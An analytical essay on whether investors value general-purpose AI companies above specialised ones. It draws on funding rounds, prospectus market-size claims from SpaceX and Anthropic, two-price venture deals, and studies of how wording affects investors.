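Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital sustains uncertainty about AGI because that uncertainty attracts money. The paper uses the term "deep hype" for promises so large and distant that nobody can check them yet. AGI suits such promises because its definition, uses, arrival date and business model are all unclear. Its promoters can say it is close enough to need funding now, but far enough away that they don't have to answer for missed deadlines. The funding they attract then makes the promises look more believable.

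The paper does not test this theory. A researcher could collect promises with deadlines from general and narrow AI companies and find cases where both kinds missed the deadlines by similar margins. If the theory is right, the general companies should lose less value in their next funding rounds than the narrow ones.

Some evidence counts against the deep hype theory. The paper says AGI has no clear path to profit, but Radical Ventures reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and that investors cite them as proof when backing neolabs. Those investors are responding at least partly to results. Deep hype is a more plausible explanation for the price of a neolab with nothing to sell.

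Companies and researchers exaggerate what narrow AI can do, too. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, says that funders' demand for quick results encourages overblown claims. One example is software that supposedly predicts criminality from a person's voice or appearance. Exaggeration would therefore explain why investors pay more for a general system only if exaggerated claims about general AI persuade them more than exaggerated claims about narrow AI.

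Investors can also pay more for a company whose claims they doubt if they expect a later buyer to believe them. According to 虎嗅网's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese version of a Forbes article, some funds that missed the chance to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic will pay high prices for shares in neolabs. If a neolab's prospects look doubtful, these funds may still be able to sell their shares to someone else while enthusiasm lasts.

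### The case for specialised systems

Some venture capitalists expect specialized AI to be more profitable than general systems. Barnes (2024), in *The Real Value of AI Isn’t General Intelligence*, argues that most of the profit lies in cheap models for particular tasks. A factory robot's controller doesn't need to be able to write poetry, and a more general model is likely to need more power and memory and may respond more slowly. Barnes expects companies to concentrate on fitting models to specific uses once the models are good enough.

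Business customers will probably decide whether he is right, because consumers can't pay enough. *Small Is Beautiful* (DSHR, 2026) cites estimates that AI platforms need about $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to justify their spending plans. Charging every adult in the United States $20 a month would raise $68.5 billion a year, about 3% of that. Most of the rest would have to come from businesses, which have good reason to compare the cost of a general model with that of a tool for one job.

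Barnes expects many of these specialised products to run on large general models. Those models could be very useful without being very profitable. If several companies offer similar models, competition will push down the price, and the businesses that adapt them for factories or hospitals could keep most of the profit. Leonis Capital suggests instead that profits may stay with the companies that own the models.

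### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors are making a sensible bet | General companies enter many new markets, and as a group they earn investors at least as much as narrow ones | As a group they earn less, even counting the biggest winners |
| Big market delusion | Rivals' valuations add up to more than their shared market can support, including for narrow companies in huge markets | Revenue grows enough to justify the combined valuations |
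| Stories raise prices | The same product raises more money when the pitch calls it general | The wording makes no difference once investors know what the product does |
| Investors plan to resell | The premium shrinks when investors have to keep their shares for years | Long-term holders pay just as much |
| Specialised systems are more profitable (Barnes) | Companies selling specialised products keep more profit than those supplying general models | Model owners keep most of the profit |

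Sensible bets and the big market delusion will be the hardest explanations to tell apart, because start-ups can take a decade to pay off and one very large success can make a group of otherwise bad investments profitable. Researchers can test the effect of wording much sooner by showing investors the same product under two descriptions.

Whether the premium should change what companies build also depends on which explanation is right. If investors are betting on access to many markets, a company has to build a system that can serve those markets. But if they are paying for a story, the company may only need to change its pitch, and its product can stay as narrow and easy to test as before.

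## Are general AI companies valued more highly than specialised ones?

In November 2026, investors valued Anthropic, which sells general-purpose AI models, at about 26 times its yearly revenue. Two months earlier, they had valued Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, at about 39 times revenue and Cognition, which makes a coding agent, at 53 times. These figures are evidence against a premium for generality, at least among companies that already have many customers. Among labs with little or no revenue, those with the most ambitious plans have much higher valuations, but famous founders and huge computing bills may explain much of the difference.

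A premium for AI of any kind is easier to find. In *AI Public & Private Premia for AI Companies*, Tunguz (2024) found that listed companies with AI products or strategies were valued about twice as highly, relative to forecast revenue, as other listed companies. Generative AI start-ups raising a Series A, usually the first large round after the seed stage, got valuations 1.5 to 2 times those of software companies as a whole. Tunguz attributed the higher valuations to faster expected growth. But the figures don't separate general AI companies from specialised ones.

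### Recent rounds

Thinking Machines Lab, Ineffable Intelligence and Flapping Airplanes are neolabs. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised its first money before it had much of a strategy, according to The Economist's *Tech giants, investor spending on AI verging on unhinged*. Ineffable wants to build what it calls a superlearner, which two partners at Sequoia, one of its investors, describe as a system that would discover all knowledge through its own experience (Huang and Lin, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). Flapping Airplanes has a more practical aim. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that it is looking for ways to train AI with less data and computing power.

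Scaled Cognition also develops its own model, but its selling point is reliability. *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla* (Dina, 2026) reports that large banks, insurers and healthcare companies already use the company's product, which the company says will not make things up.

| Date | Company | What it promised | Raised | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
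| 2025 | Thinking Machines | New AI models, with few details | $2bn | $10bn | None | – |
| April 2026 | Ineffable | Superintelligence | $1.1bn | $5.1bn | None reported | – |
| October 2026 | Flapping Airplanes | Cheaper AI training | $1bn | $6bn | None | – |
| June 2026 | Scaled Cognition | Reliable AI for businesses | $100m | $750m | Not published | – |
| May 2026 | Cognition | A coding agent | Over $1bn | $26bn | $492m | 53 |
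| September 2026 | Cognition | A coding agent | Over $2bn | $48bn | Almost $900m | 53 |
| September 2026 | Harvey | AI for legal work | $550m | $15.5bn | Over $400m | 39 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | General AI models | $81bn | $1.75tn | $67bn | 26 |

### Companies with revenue

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At that rate, annual revenue would be $67.2 billion, so the company was worth about 26 times its annualised revenue.

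The multiple rose from about 22 at the $83 offering price to about 30 when trading opened at $111.50. Reports of the closing valuation differ. The $1.3tn reported by Bhuiyan (2026) in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* would make the multiple only 19. Both reports put the share price at about $97, so the difference seems to come from the number of shares, which would be about 18 billion for the higher valuation and 13.4 billion for the lower one. Share counts can differ because some include shares promised to staff but not yet issued. All of these multiples are lower than Harvey's.

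*Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Harvey's revenue had just passed $400 million a year when it raised money at a $15.5 billion valuation, which is almost 39 times revenue. A month earlier, *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) had reported talks at the same valuation on revenue of $350 million, or 44 times revenue. The Swedish article *AI-bolaget som tar över advokatjobben värderas till 140 miljarder* (Colliander, 2026) says that valuations in legal AI are rising faster than revenue. Harvey's own valuation had risen 40% in the five months before the talks, but it then stayed the same while revenue grew.

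Investors seem to have valued Cognition closely in line with its revenue. Its valuation rose 85% between May and September 2026 and its revenue rose 83%, according to figures in The Next Web's *Cognition’s valuation doubled in 15 weeks*. Investors have since offered to value it at $70 billion to $80 billion, though Dina's *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (2026) describes the talks as early. Cognition would need yearly revenue of $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion for that valuation to stay at 53 times revenue.

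Cognition's agent works almost entirely on software, where it writes code, investigates faults and looks for security holes without a person approving each step. The company's high multiple is therefore evidence against a premium for generality, but it could reflect a premium for autonomy. Harvey's lower multiple fits that idea, though two companies in different industries are weak evidence for it.

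Different growth rates may explain the gap between Cognition and Anthropic without any premium. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, while Cognition's grew 83% in 15 weeks, or about 69% a quarter. If both companies kept growing at these rates, the valuations in the table would be the same multiple of each company's revenue about 14 months later. An investor who expected this might find the two prices equally attractive. Anthropic's revenue was also about 75 times Cognition's, and a company that large usually finds it harder to keep growing so fast.

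How companies report revenue also affects the comparison. Cognition publishes run-rate revenue, which scales revenue from a recent period, such as a month, up to a full year. For a growing company, this gives a higher figure than annualising a full quarter's revenue. If Anthropic's revenue grew steadily through the third quarter, September alone would imply about $76 billion a year and a multiple of 23. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Annualising those nine months would raise the multiple to about 40, roughly level with Harvey's. But the September estimate is the fairer comparison because Harvey's multiple uses its latest revenue, and it makes Anthropic look even cheaper relative to its revenue.

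A revenue multiple also leaves out costs. Many specialised products run on another company's general model. A business that pays 40 cents of each dollar of revenue to a model supplier should be worth less than one with the same revenue and growth that keeps the 40 cents. If investors valued model owners more highly for this reason, they would be paying for profit, even though the difference would look like a premium for generality.

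Investors paid a great deal for Harvey and Cognition despite their specialisation, but both companies are also unusually successful, so their valuations don't show what investors pay for a typical specialised company. A legal start-up with slow growth would probably have a much lower multiple, or no new round to announce. Companies in medicine or science could differ too, because they may have to run trials or satisfy regulators before they can sell anything.

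Fortune (2025) named start-ups focused on particular industries among the biggest winners from that year's run of rapid funding rounds. Harvey's valuation reached $3 billion and then $5 billion in the first half of 2025. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, rose in value from $2.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $29.3 billion in November 2025, and SpaceX announced a $60 billion takeover of it in June 2026. These founders had little reason to feel pressure from investors to make their products more general.

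### Companies without revenue

The best evidence for a premium comes from comparing Ineffable with Scaled Cognition. Both develop their own AI models, and they raised money two months apart. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), an announcement by the law firm that advised Ineffable, gives a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion, so the pre-money valuation was $4 billion. If the reported $750 million for Scaled Cognition is also a post-money figure, its pre-money valuation was $650 million. That makes Ineffable, which promised superintelligence, worth about six times as much as Scaled Cognition, which promised reliability, even though large companies were already using Scaled Cognition's product.

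But Flapping Airplanes has a higher valuation than Ineffable without promising superintelligence. Its valuation quadrupled between January and October 2026, when it still had no product on sale. One of its founders, Asher Spector, told Bloomberg that getting 10% more out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". EconoTimes reports that Anthropic alone has about $70.7 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments due within a year. Cutting that by a tenth would save Anthropic about $7 billion, which is more than Flapping Airplanes' valuation. Flapping Airplanes would keep only part of any saving, and not all of that money goes on chips. Still, investors could justify the valuation by the size of the market for one narrow improvement.

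This makes it hard to tell whether investors prefer general AI or just big markets. Flapping Airplanes plans to sell its methods to other AI companies, many of which build general systems, so its investors depend on general AI succeeding but don't need Flapping Airplanes to build it.

Investors may also be looking for companies that resemble earlier winners. Tom Biegala, a founding partner at the venture firm Bison Ventures, told Fortune (2025) that some investors fall into the trap of thinking every new AI model company will look like OpenAI or Anthropic, and assign it a large value for the chance that it does. Both of those companies sell general models. If the first great successes in AI had been drug-design companies, these investors might now be paying extra for specialised biology labs. A founder deciding what to build would face the same incentive whatever the investors' reason.

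A neolab's valuation can rise quickly. After raising its first round at a $10 billion valuation, Thinking Machines was in talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. But a price in talks is weaker evidence than a completed round, because investors can still walk away or ask for better terms.

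### Why announced valuations mislead

A headline valuation is the post-money figure that a company announces to the press. It can be much higher than the average valuation at which investors bought, because some companies now sell shares at two prices in what is effectively one round. *The Art of the Two-Step*, a guide to these deals by the law firm Foley, describes a lead investor buying at a $200 million valuation and other investors buying three to eight weeks later at $500 million. The company then announces the $500 million figure.

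Suppose the lead investor in that example puts in $40 million and gets 20% of the company. The later investors put in $50 million and get 10%, which dilutes the lead investor's share to 18%. Together they have paid $90 million for 28% of the company, an average valuation of about $321 million. The headline figure of $500 million is 56% higher.

Starcloud, which wants to put data centres in space, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. The venture firm Benchmark had bought the first part of the round at a $250 million valuation only days before the rest closed, according to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*. The Currency reports that the valuation of another start-up, Serval, rose by $600 million in less than a week.

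One investor told Newcomer that about a quarter of the deals he had seen in recent months had two prices, and six other early-stage investors gave similar accounts. A partner at Sequoia called the practice rare. Its defenders say that a famous firm's backing helps a start-up, so the firm deserves a discount. Foley adds that an AI company's prospects can change within days, such as after a strong test result or a large contract. That could justify a higher second price, but not if everyone had agreed both prices at the start.

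The higher price can also be used against competitors. *Why AI Startups Are Selling the Same Equity at Two Different Prices*, by Temkin, quotes the investor Jason Shuman, who says a huge headline valuation can scare other venture firms away from backing the second and third companies in a market. Temkin's example is Aaru, which simulates customers for market research. Its lead investor, Redpoint, bought most of its shares at a $450 million valuation and the rest at $1 billion. Aaru's product is fairly specialised, so companies promising general AI are not the only ones that use two prices.

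Two-price rounds could change the answer for companies with revenue. If Harvey's valuation were as overstated as the one in the worked example, its multiple would fall from 39 to about 25, just below Anthropic's 26. With the same adjustment, Cognition's would still be about 34. Two-price rounds are less likely to explain the gap between Ineffable and Scaled Cognition. Even if Ineffable's investors had paid half the announced price on average and Scaled Cognition's had paid in full, Ineffable's valuation would still have been more than three times as high.

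A second problem affects rounds with a single price. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which come with rights that the founders' and employees' shares lack. Suppose investors pay $100 million for 10% of a company, with a right to get their money back first if someone buys it. The headline valuation is $1 billion. If the company later sells for $300 million, the investors can take $100 million instead of the $30 million that 10% would otherwise give them. Their shares are therefore worth more than the others, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares overstates the company's value.

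Anthropic's stock-market price largely avoids this problem, since the public bought ordinary shares. But the offering covered only about 5% of the company, using the higher share count, so a small fraction of the shares set the price for all of them. The price still changes when investors learn something new. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic lost about 4% of its expected value when investors learned its third-quarter revenue. A private company's valuation stays the same until its next funding round. In September, Kahn (2026) still gave Ineffable's value as $5 billion in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, more than four months after investors had agreed to that figure.

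### Founders, computing costs and chip suppliers

Ineffable's founder, David Silver, came from Google DeepMind, where researchers used methods like the ones he now favours to build game-playing systems that beat human champions. By September 2026, Ineffable had given six more people the title of cofounder, including other DeepMind veterans. Investors may have been paying for these people, who could also have raised a lot of money for a narrow product. Unless we compare Ineffable with companies whose founders had similar backgrounds but chose to build specialised tools, we can't tell how much of the $4 billion was for Silver's plan rather than for Silver himself.

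Computing costs affect valuations because labs that need more computing have to raise more money. If a lab needs $1 billion and its founders won't sell more than a fifth of the company, it has to find investors who accept a valuation of at least $5 billion. A lab that needs $100 million can sell the same share at a valuation of $500 million. If all the valuations in the table are post-money, the neolabs sold larger stakes than Scaled Cognition did. Ineffable sold about 22%, Thinking Machines 20% and Flapping Airplanes 17%, compared with 13% for Scaled Cognition.

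An expensive plan affects which labs we see, though it doesn't by itself make a lab worth $5 billion, since investors could have refused to fund it. If investors had valued Ineffable at only $500 million, it could not have raised $1.1 billion, and it might have dropped its plan or never started. The expensive labs in the news are those that found investors willing to pay a high price, while cheaper labs can survive with lower valuations. This difference makes the average general lab look more valuable even if investors don't care about generality.

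A chipmaker can accept a higher valuation for an AI lab than a venture firm can, because the lab may spend the investment on the chipmaker's own products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $100 million in a lab, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $40 million to make. The chipmaker earns $60 million in profit on the sale, so its shares in the lab have a net cost of $40 million. This advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because the chipmaker could have sold the same chips to someone else.

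Investment from suppliers such as chipmakers probably benefits companies that train large models more than those that need little computing, so it could raise the valuations of general AI companies even if no ordinary investor preferred them. The Next Web reports that Nvidia committed more than $40 billion to shares in AI companies in 2026. Nvidia has invested in both Flapping Airplanes and Cognition, whose agent it uses in designing chips. Anthropic planned to sell $26 billion of shares to a group of suppliers and technology companies that included Nvidia, AMD and Google, in addition to its flotation. Ambrogi's list of 15 investors in Harvey's round includes no chipmaker.

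Several venture capital firms back both general and specialised companies. Sequoia has invested in the general labs Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes and in Harvey, which sells legal software. Lightspeed helped lead rounds for Ineffable and Harvey. Differences between investors therefore cannot fully explain the differences in valuation. A researcher with access to one such firm's records could compare the valuations it offered general and specialised start-ups in the same year, allowing for their founders, revenue growth and computing needs. Rejected offers would be especially useful because press reports cover only completed deals.

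## What do AI companies tell investors, and does the wording raise money?

In May 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, told investors it could sell to a market worth $28.5 trillion a year. The claim is in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The claimed market was about 1,500 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Nearly all of it was AI, which SpaceX had entered in February by buying xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. The figures below come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

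| Business | Revenue in 2025 | Share of revenue | Claimed market | Share of claimed market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | $4.1bn | 22% | $0.4tn | 1% |
| Connectivity (Starlink) | $11.4bn | 61% | $1.6tn | 6% |
| AI | $3.2bn | 17% | $26.5tn | 93% |

A month before the filing became public, Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) reported that SpaceX was turning to AI for businesses. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) described SpaceX as marketing itself to investors as an AI company. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss about three times its revenue.

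### How SpaceX got to $28.5 trillion

Parts of the calculation are easy to follow. For AI infrastructure, SpaceX starts with a forecast that the world's data centres will need 235 gigawatts of power in 2030, and assumes that AI will use 70% of it. Dividing this AI share by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for cooling, gives 104 million chips. If the chips were rented out 80% of the time at $3.33 an hour each, they would earn about $2.4 trillion a year.

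SpaceX's estimate uses a 2030 forecast for the number of chips but the 2025 rent for each chip. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, a critique of the filing, points out that the rent had already fallen from about $8 an hour in early 2023. At $1.75 an hour, which Cape Fear thinks plausible for 2030, SpaceX's method gives less than $1.3 trillion.

The largest item, at 80% of the whole claim, is $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", meaning AI software for businesses. Cape Fear Advisors traces the figure to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, which put the world's digital economy at $22.7 trillion. That total includes online shopping, phone services, streaming and digital banking. If Cape Fear is right, SpaceX has counted money people spend through computers as potential spending on its software. The forecasts Cape Fear collected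 for all business software in 2030 range from $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

Cape Fear is probably right about enterprise applications, because the two figures match exactly and SpaceX lists the Digital Cooperation Organization's report among its sources. But this explanation is an inference, and Cape Fear's reconstructions are not always right. For example, it derives SpaceX's $870 billion broadband market from 1.75 billion households paying $42 a month, whereas SpaceX used 1.8 billion households paying $31 and then added business and government customers.

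SpaceX warns readers not to give its market estimates "undue weight". Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, calls market figures in prospectuses "notoriously optimistic", though he thinks the case for a company with rockets, satellites and AI is hard to dismiss entirely. A huge market figure can influence even investors who don't believe it, because a small share of that market would still bring in a lot of revenue. For SpaceX, 0.1% of $22.7 trillion would be $22.7 billion a year, more than its entire revenue in 2025. A company whose software has a market of at most $100 million a year would get no more than $100,000 from the same share.

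### Counting wages instead of software sales

Anthropic reportedly reached an even larger number by a different method. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion. According to *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026), the company counted the value of all the work AI models could do, whereas a software company would normally count what customers spend on software.

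Suppose a firm pays ten accountants $80,000 a year each and spends $600 a year on software for each of them. A company that sells accounting software can count $6,000 a year of possible revenue from this firm. A company that says its AI can do the accountants' jobs can count $800,000, about 133 times as much.

An AI company can count wages as part of its potential market only if it promises a lot of autonomy. If an accountant still has to direct the program and check its work, the customer must keep paying the accountant, and the AI company can compete only for the software budget. Generality lets the company add up the wages of many professions. A maker of legal AI could count lawyers' pay, while Anthropic can also include accountants, engineers and office staff. So an investor who takes these totals seriously has a reason to prefer autonomy and generality, and a founder who wants to claim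 a bigger market has a reason to promise them.

Wages overstate what the AI company could earn, because few firms would replace their accountants with software that cost just as much. If the AI cost a quarter of the accountants' pay, the firm in the example would spend $200,000, and competition between AI companies could push the price far lower. Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* says the $30 trillion is closer to a payroll than a market. The brokerage compares it with the combined yearly sales of 191 large and medium-sized American technology companies, about $2.4 trillion.

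Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture firm Backed VC, told Nolan that professional investors would treat the $30 trillion figure as a kind of mission statement and make their own forecasts from Anthropic's contracts and the products it planned to release soon. He expected them to look harder at Anthropic's reported aim of almost $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of $30 trillion. He thought members of the public were more likely to take the larger number literally.

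If Brunicki is right, these totals should matter more in a public share sale than in a venture round. Companies can also claim such totals without general AI. In 2019 the taxi company Uber, which offered one kind of service, claimed a $6 trillion market by counting the miles people travel in private cars and on public transport. Analysts at the time criticised the figure as marketing.

### AGI in SpaceX's prospectus

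SpaceX also promises general and humanlike AI. It says that AI is "rapidly converging toward AGI", and that the value of AGI comes from making "limitless duplicates of human-like intelligence". SpaceX argues that running all those duplicates will take enormous amounts of cheap computing power, which it plans to supply from data centres on Earth and in orbit. An investor who expects AGI soon therefore has a reason to pay for SpaceX's data centres, even if another company builds the best model.

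Elsewhere in the same document, SpaceX describes AI as an amplifier for human minds, not a substitute for them, and says people will remain at the centre of judgement and strategy. Yet it also describes a shift from tools to "autonomous agents and companions", and a planned product called Macrohard that could carry out entire business processes, including management. These passages are hard to reconcile, but the first could reassure readers worried about job losses, while the plans for more autonomous AI could appeal to those estimating the size of the market.

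This resembles the "deep hype" that Belsunces Gonçalves describes, in which a vague technology attracts many kinds of investor. But the prospectus also makes many specific claims that people can check, such as 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features. Because SpaceX bought an AI company and started describing itself as one within a few months, its share price doesn't show how much investors paid for the description.

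### What Anthropic tells investors about danger

Anthropic was making very large claims about automation before it had much revenue. In 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a slide deck the company was using to raise money. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day, and wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

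The second prediction gave investors a reason to hurry, since money that arrived in 2027 might be too late. None of the leading companies has yet moved too far ahead for the others to catch up, though it is too early to say the prediction was wrong. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, partly because its models had become less useful in practice than theirs.

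When Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, it was describing itself to the general public as well as to venture firms. After a close reading, Mowshowitz concluded that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic is therefore promising much more autonomous AI, because an AI that does a growing share of AI research has to make many decisions that researchers used to make.

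His other main complaint is that Anthropic plays down the danger. He says the company mentions existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future) only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats getting AI to behave as intended as an ordinary engineering problem. He also thinks the company understates how much it is willing to give up for safety. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

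The cover of the prospectus fits this reading. Anthropic mentions AI safety there twice, as a company commitment and as an area of its trustees' expertise. It gives its public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", but doesn't say there what could go wrong with the technology. This is weak evidence, because companies use the cover mainly to describe the shares and who controls the votes, and leave the dangers to a later chapter on risk. Mowshowitz also takes the possibility of human extinction very seriously, and a reader who thought it remote might find the same passages quite frank.

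Mowshowitz found that Anthropic played down the dangers of AI when selling shares to the public. We would expect the opposite if Anthropic agreed with some critics of the industry, who believe that warnings of catastrophe attract investors by making the product sound powerful. A company also has a legal reason to include warnings in a prospectus, since shareholders can sue over serious risks that it left out. If Anthropic still kept its warnings short, it probably thought that investors would pay less if the warnings were longer.

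That would be a different kind of pressure from the one critics usually describe. Investors who like the promise of autonomy and dislike hearing about its dangers could push a company to talk more about the promise than the dangers, even if its engineers worked as hard on safety as on autonomy.

### What founders said about the word "AI"

Lawyers and bankers help founders write prospectuses, so the best source on what founders themselves think about the language they use is *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022). Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 people from 20 young American companies that used AI, machine learning or predictive analytics. Seven of the companies worked in healthcare, six in business analytics and five in fitness and wellness. All 20 had raised less than $50 million or were still in their early funding rounds. The researchers asked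 about funding, regulation and how the companies built their products, then sorted the answers by theme.

Thirteen of the 23 said "AI" had no precise technical meaning but helped to impress investors and customers. One called it "just a buzz word". Founders complained about rivals who used the label for ordinary software, and admitted to similar marketing. Few could give a concrete example of the word bringing in money. One suggested that it appealed to junior staff at venture firms because they feared their boss would blame them years later for missing a great investment.

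Investors sometimes reacted badly when founders talked about scientific quality. Two founders described nearly identical meetings in which investors dismissed their technical presentations as "science projects" or "high school projects". Another founder said that outsiders wanted to see an accuracy above 90% but did not ask what it measured. If the right answer was too rarely among the program's three best guesses, the company could report how often it was among the best five, which would raise the percentage without changing the program.

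In the case most worrying for safety, a founder trained the company's model on varied data so that it would work for new people and situations. This made its test results look worse than those of competitors who used simpler, more uniform data. An investor who compared only the headline scores would have preferred the less reliable product.

Even so, the founders mostly said that they changed their pitch but not their technical work. They described careful data selection, suitable tests and, in one case, checks by independent academics. Winecoff and Watkins call this "concealment", a term from research on organisations for appearing to meet outsiders' expectations while doing something else internally. The founders' accounts support the second link in the claim, that companies know what investors like, and count against the third, that companies change their designs because of it.

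People have a reason to tell an interviewer that their marketing is exaggerated but their engineering is sound, and the researchers did not inspect the products. The sample was small and included some of the researchers' own contacts. The founders were also talking about "AI" in general, before ChatGPT made general-purpose chatbots famous. Now that almost every start-up uses the word, it probably does less to set a company apart, and founders may need a stronger term such as "agent" or "superintelligence".

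Some founders avoided the pressure by not taking venture capital. One recalled that investors at a previous company wanted publicity to raise the valuation in the next funding round, when the business needed to grow slowly. Five interviewees had used crowdfunding, in which many people each invest a small amount, and several liked it because it left them in control. Others chose their investors carefully or ended talks with those whose aims differed from their own.

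### Does changing the words change the price?

The clearest evidence that wording can affect share prices comes from the internet boom of the late 1990s. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 listed companies that adopted internet-style names, such as those ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares rose about 74% more than the wider market's movement would predict. Companies that did little business online gained about as much as those that did a lot, so investors seem to have responded to the name.

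Internet shares were already expensive. Nolan reports that in October 1999, 199 internet companies had a combined value of $450 billion, about 21 times their sales of $21 billion. After the crash, some companies took the internet out of their names, and Cooper and other colleagues found in 2005 that their shares rose as well. So the effect of a name change depended on whether investors were excited about the internet at the time.

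Something similar happened with blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. In December 2017 a drinks company, Long Island Iced Tea, announced that it would rename itself Long Blockchain, and its share price nearly tripled in a day. *I Am a Blockchain Too* (Cahill et al., 2020) found that when listed companies around the world made announcements about blockchain, their share prices rose by an average of about 5% that day. This is much smaller than the dotcom effect. Many of these companies were also announcing actual projects, so part of the gain may have been a reasonable response to news.

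Venture investors meet the founders and have weeks to examine the product, so we might expect names to influence them less than people who can buy a listed share seconds after reading a headline. The most relevant study of venture capital is Pontikes (2012), *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, which followed about 4,500 American software companies from 1990 to 2002. Pontikes used press releases to identify the market labels each company claimed, and measured how ambiguous each label was. A label was ambiguous if many different kinds of companies used it, so a reader could learn little about the product from it.

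Companies with ambiguous labels appealed less to customers but more to venture capitalists. Customers want to know what a product does before they buy it, while a venture investor hoping for one enormous success may prefer a company that has not yet committed to one market. This finding is relevant to the rival explanation that companies build general systems because customers want them. If customers and investors had the same tastes, ambiguous labels would have either helped with both or hurt with both.

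But an ambiguous label is different from a general product. A company could describe a narrow scheduling tool as "business intelligence", while ChatGPT does many tasks and its users know roughly what they are getting. The companies Pontikes observed had also chosen their own labels. Founders with newer ideas may have chosen vaguer labels because no clear one existed yet, and investors may have liked the ideas rather than the labels.

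Studies of live pitches find that the way founders speak also affects investors. *Sizing Up Entrepreneurial Potential* (Huang et al., 2021) found that investors saw more room for growth in companies when founders spoke abstractly, about the broad purpose of the business, than when they gave concrete details. Women tended to speak more concretely, which put them at a disadvantage. A founder with an X-ray tool could talk about "transforming diagnosis" without changing the tool.

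In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma used software to analyse the faces, voices and words in more than 1,100 recorded pitches to start-up accelerators, which give young companies a little money and training. A pitch that was one standard deviation more positive (roughly the gap between an average pitch and one more positive than five in six) was about 3 percentage points more likely to be funded, a large difference given that fewer than one in ten were. Among the funded companies, those with more positive pitches later performed worse. This suggests that the investors were making a mistake, because those companies should have done at least as well as the others if a positive pitch were a sign of a good business.

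Together, these studies make it likely that wording affects investment, including by professionals. None tested the words "AGI" or "agent", and their effect sizes differ too much to give an estimate for AI companies today. The dotcom result also comes from an extreme moment in the market. A direct test would show investors the same product, randomly described as an "agent" or as "software".

### When a company has to build what it described

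Long Island Iced Tea could change its name without changing its drinks. Claims of this kind affect who gets money but have no direct effect on safety, because the product stays the same. Similarly, SpaceX can claim a market of $28.5 trillion without promising to win that much in sales, so falling short would not break a promise.

Other statements are harder to make without following through. A company that says it is developing an agent has to employ people to develop one. A company that makes a false claim about a current product can be penalised for AI washing, which means misleading people about what its AI does. A company that gives a date will face questions when the date arrives, because investors can see whether it has done what it said. For example, SpaceX says it expects to begin putting AI data centres into orbit as early as 2028.

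A company's spending is a better guide than its wording to the kind of claim it has made. SpaceX, for example, was clearly doing more than adding AI to its pitch. It put $12.7 billion of capital spending into AI in 2025, about 61% of its total, and the share rose to 76% in the first three months of 2026. It also agreed to pay as much as $10 billion in fees if it decided against buying Cursor, which makes AI coding tools.

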